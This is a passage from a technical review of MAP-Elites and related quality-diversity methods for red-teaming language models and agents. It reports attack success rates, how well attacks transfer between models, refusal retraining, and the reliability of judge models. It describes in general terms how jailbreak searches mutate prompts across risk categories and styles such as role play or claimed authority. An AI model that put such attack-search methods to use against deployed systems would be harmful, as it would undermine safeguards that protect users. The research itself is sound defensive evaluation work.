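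*RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor to Rainbow Teaming, prints that method beside plain MAP-Elites. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before the mutation, while MAP-Elites chooses it afterward. Choosing the cell first avoids relying on a classifier that might put prompts in the wrong cell, and it keeps the mutator from skipping whole categories. But if the mutator fails to use role play when instructed to, the prompt still goes in the role-play column.

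Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparing two responses over scoring one because earlier work found that models agree with people more often on comparisons. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches that score, no later prompt can replace that prompt.

### What the first maps showed

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts on the maps for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B to be successful attacks, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are small and now old. These percentages cover only the best prompt found for each cell, so they measure how many cells had a working attack, not how often attempts succeeded.

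Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cells. Both did worse, which supports Mouret and Clune's idea that a solution in one cell can lead to a solution in another.

The maps were partly specific to each model. On average, prompts worked about half as often on other models as on the one they were found for, but those found for Mistral 7B worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B.

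To repair Llama 2-chat 7B, the researchers trained it to refuse the prompts from 12 maps, then tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the search again on the repaired model, the rate reached 39%. The second figure is a better measure of the repair because the 300 held-out prompts came from searches against the old model. Zohdinasab's retraining experiments with DeepAtash also tested on inputs from searches against the old model, and did not repeat the search after retraining.

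### Later maps

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) keeps the axes of risk and style. It reports higher coverage and a higher QD-score (the sum of the scores of all filled cells) than every method it was compared with.

*T-MAP* (2026) applied MAP-Elites to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its map has 64 cells, and it grades each attack by how far the agent got in carrying it out. Many of its cells held attacks that the agent completed, whereas a competing method's map held mostly attacks that were only partly completed.

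Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, replaced the categories with two scales from 0 to 1: how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority the writer claims. GPT-5-Mini scores each prompt on both scales, and the map has 25 × 25 cells. Two other models judge the harm in each response, also from 0 to 1, and a cell counts as failing above 0.5:

| Target model | Search budget | Filled cells | Failing cells |
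|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15,000 | 63.0% | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15,000 | 36.3% | 146 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 15,000 | 72.3% | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3,000 | 27.9% | 146 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3,000 | 24.3% | 128 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,000 | 23.5% | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3,000 | 23.2% | 85 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3,000 | 18.6% | 71 |

The two budgets aren't comparable. Results for Mistral Large 3 also varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 77 failing cells) that its first place in the shorter runs means little. On Llama-3-8B, random prompts reached 30 failing cells with the same budget, while PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt towards one goal, reached 291. Much of the gain over random prompts therefore doesn't require a map.

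GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50, which Munshi and colleagues describe as a hard ceiling. The ceiling may come from the scoring, because their settings give equal weight to the judges' votes and their average probability. If the score is the average of the two, a response that both judges vote safe can't score above 0.50. In that case, the lack of failing cells would still be a good result for GPT-5-Mini, but its average score of 0.47 wouldn't mean that it nearly failed.

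They also tested defences that filter or rewrite a prompt before it reaches Llama-3-8B, and conclude that such defences can't eliminate the failing regions. With the strongest rewriter, the share of filled cells that failed fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%. But the search filled far fewer cells, so the number of failing cells fell from 370 to about 107. Most of that improvement doesn't show in the percentage, which counts only filled cells. The settings include a minimum harm score for filling an empty cell, so some of the newly empty cells may be ones where the defence worked.

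### Whether judges agree with people

Samvelyan and colleagues checked their evaluators against human judgments on 100 responses. People agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81%, and with Llama Guard 78%. By this measure, the models judge responses nearly as well as a second person.

Their other results are less reassuring. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 prompts for 100 specific harmful behaviours; one classifier counted 8 successes, while Llama Guard counted 66. In a cyberattack experiment, the automated evaluation marked every prompt on four maps as successful, while human experts accepted 94%, 92%, 80% and 80%.

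A search also magnifies a judge's mistakes, because it keeps whatever the judge scores as a failure. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and the search tries 20 prompts in each cell. If the mistakes are independent, about 64% of cells will contain at least one false failure (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if every response is safe. Using one model to guide the search and another to evaluate the final map, as Samvelyan and colleagues mostly did, reduces this problem unless the models make the same mistakes. People should still check a sample from the final map, because the judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses doesn't show how often it is right about the responses the search selected.

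How well a judge performs depends on what it is judging. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots and car assistants, including two BMW systems. Their judge had an F-measure of 0.79 on harmful answers, 0.71 on answers about navigation and 0.96 on answers about car controls. People agreed only moderately on whether a navigation answer was direct enough, so no judge could have matched all of them.

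Some tasks allow a stricter oracle. When a driver asks for the windows to be closed, Sorokin and colleagues can compare the requested state of the car with its final state. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) used MAP-Elites to test models that grade each step of a mathematical solution. They edited correct solutions to make the final answer wrong, and counted a failure if the grade went up. A program checked the final answers, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

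### Whether each cell is a separate weakness

Risk categories and styles overlap, so one prompt can fit several cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that discards near-copies of the parent prompt, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%. But self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search was reusing a few effective prompts across the map. Even with the filter, prompts from different parents can be nearly the same, since it compares each prompt only with its parent. *T-MAP* warns that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity and also compares the wording of its 64 final prompts. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also supports tracking the spread of attacks alongside their success rate.

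Failures on differently worded prompts may also share a cause. For example, a model that complies whenever a prompt claims authority could fail in every cell of a column. As with digits, retraining on the failures from one cell at a time would help show whether failures in different cells have separate causes.

Covering most of a map doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. Shihab and Afrin distinguish cells that a search has visited, cells where it has found a failure, and cells that a repair has made safe. To illustrate the difference, they repaired 96% of the cells in an artificial map of 576 cells with known severities. The worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity. When they repaired a real grading model, they credited the improvement to training on failures, not to the diversity of the map.

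Sorokin and colleagues' tool, STELLAR-D, searches for diverse failures without using MAP-Elites. It evolves combinations of features, such as tone, type of restaurant and spelling errors, and has a language model turn each combination into a request. It rewards requests that differ from failures it has already saved. To compare methods, the researchers grouped all the failures by similarity instead of placing them on a map, drew equal numbers from each method and counted how many groups each sample reached. An ordinary search for failures reached 72% of the groups on average, while the best diversified version reached 78%, the same as random testing. Rewarding diversity therefore restored the variety lost by searching, but added none beyond that. The diversified search was still useful because it usually found more failures than random testing. With GPT-5 in the open-source navigation system,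 it found 116 on average, compared with 56 for random testing.

### Agents in a simulator

*DreamTest* tests agents that learned by trial and error to park a car, keep a simulated humanoid upright or drive a small car. Its main idea is to predict which simulations are worth running by using a world model, a network that has learned how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. This network is trained on records of every step the agent took while learning, so its training data require no extra simulations. *DreamTest* has no feature map and isn't a form of MAP-Elites.

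Given a new road or parking layout, the world model imagines several episodes and scores each one:

score = Σ (probability that the episode ends at step t) × (predicted chance of failure at step t)

Suppose an episode could end at step 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the predicted chances of failure at those steps are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.50. The tool averages the scores of the imagined episodes and uses the average to choose 50 layouts or starting positions for the real simulator.

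In its best configurations, *DreamTest* found an average of 14.5 new failures per run in parking, compared with 11.2 for the best competing surrogate. It found 21.5 compared with 17.6 for the humanoid, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and 12.2 compared with 6.8 in driving. A failure counted as new even if its set-up differed from that of every recorded failure only in the fourth decimal place of one number.

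The researchers therefore also grouped failures by what happened, such as how the car's distance from the centre line changed over time. They repeated the grouping with every number of clusters from 2 to 40, which is a good way to address the problem that grid size can decide which tool wins. DreamTest covered the most clusters in most comparisons. However, they didn't draw equal numbers of failures from each tool, so part of DreamTest's lead may come from finding more failures.

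Driving also provided a clear example of a search getting stuck. When DreamTest guided a genetic algorithm that started from known failures, an average of 36.8 of the 50 tests failed, but 33.0 of those were exact repeats. The other failures covered only 1.1 clusters. Ranking fresh random roads with the same world model found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters.

### Agents that search the web

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EMBERS*, tested deep research systems, which split a question into smaller ones, search the web and combine what they find. They began by reading the records of 384 wrong answers. In 65.6% of them, the system made its first uncorrected mistake when interpreting or splitting the question; in 24.2%, during the search; and in 10.2%, in the final reasoning.

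EMBERS uses nine mutation rules based on these mistakes, such as replacing a name with an indirect description or adding true but irrelevant background. It applies the rules to questions that the system has answered correctly three times in a row, and uses a web search to check that the right answer stays the same. It can also change a search query partway through a task and let the system continue from there.

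EMBERS is a fuzzer rather than a form of MAP-Elites. It labels each test with its original question and the last rule applied. When the system still answers correctly, EMBERS keeps the test for further changes only if the system took more steps than on any earlier test with the same label. These labels resemble the cells of a MAP-Elites map, but EMBERS keeps the old test alongside the new one, and it doesn't look for the worst failure in each cell.

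In 16 set-ups run for 24 hours each, EMBERS found 8,340 failures, 3.21 times as many as the best competing tool. In a sample of 384 tests, people judged that 93% kept the original question's intent and 89% kept all the information needed to answer it. They confirmed 88% of the judge's verdicts. The competing tool kept the intent in only 28% of its tests, so many of the failures it reported probably weren't real, and the real gap is likely larger.

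Some of the 8,340 failures may be due to chance. A system that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing the three initial runs, and will fail 20% of later runs even if nobody changes the question. Li and colleagues ran each changed question only once. Rerunning the unchanged questions equally often would have shown how many failures the changes caused.

The EMBERS paper acknowledges that different questions and rules don't prove different defects. EMBERS found only 4.59% fewer failures when it stopped using these descriptions to choose what to keep, so tracking diversity contributed little to the total. The paper doesn't report how this change affected the variety of the failures.

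### Judged and measured features

A map of prompts still helps a developer in much the same way as a map of digits. If failures fill the row for fraud, the developer knows which refusals to add to the training data, and can then rerun the search to see whether it still finds failures there.

But categories have no natural order, so a failing cell five columns away from another isn't necessarily more different from it than one in the next column. The sparseness scores used for digits and roads would therefore be meaningless. A tester also can't make the map's cells finer without inventing new categories.

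Judged features are less repeatable too. Counting pixels gives the same value for an image's boldness every time, but two judges may disagree about a prompt's style. If a judge gets each of two features right 80% of the time, and its errors on them are independent, it puts only 64% of prompts in the right cell. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* repeated its evaluation with a second judge of style, and its method still came out ahead. That supports its ranking of the methods, but the two judges could still have put many of the same prompts in different cells.

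Numerical scales restore the order but can create false patterns. Munshi and colleagues found narrow bands of low harm on Llama-3-8B's map at authority scores of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and suggest that models recognise authority at distinct thresholds. A scorer that favours round numbers could produce similar bands. Each row of the map is 0.04 high. If the rows start at 0, those starting at 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76 contain no multiple of 0.05, so such a scorer would place few prompts in them. Plotting the raw scores would show whether they cluster at round numbers.
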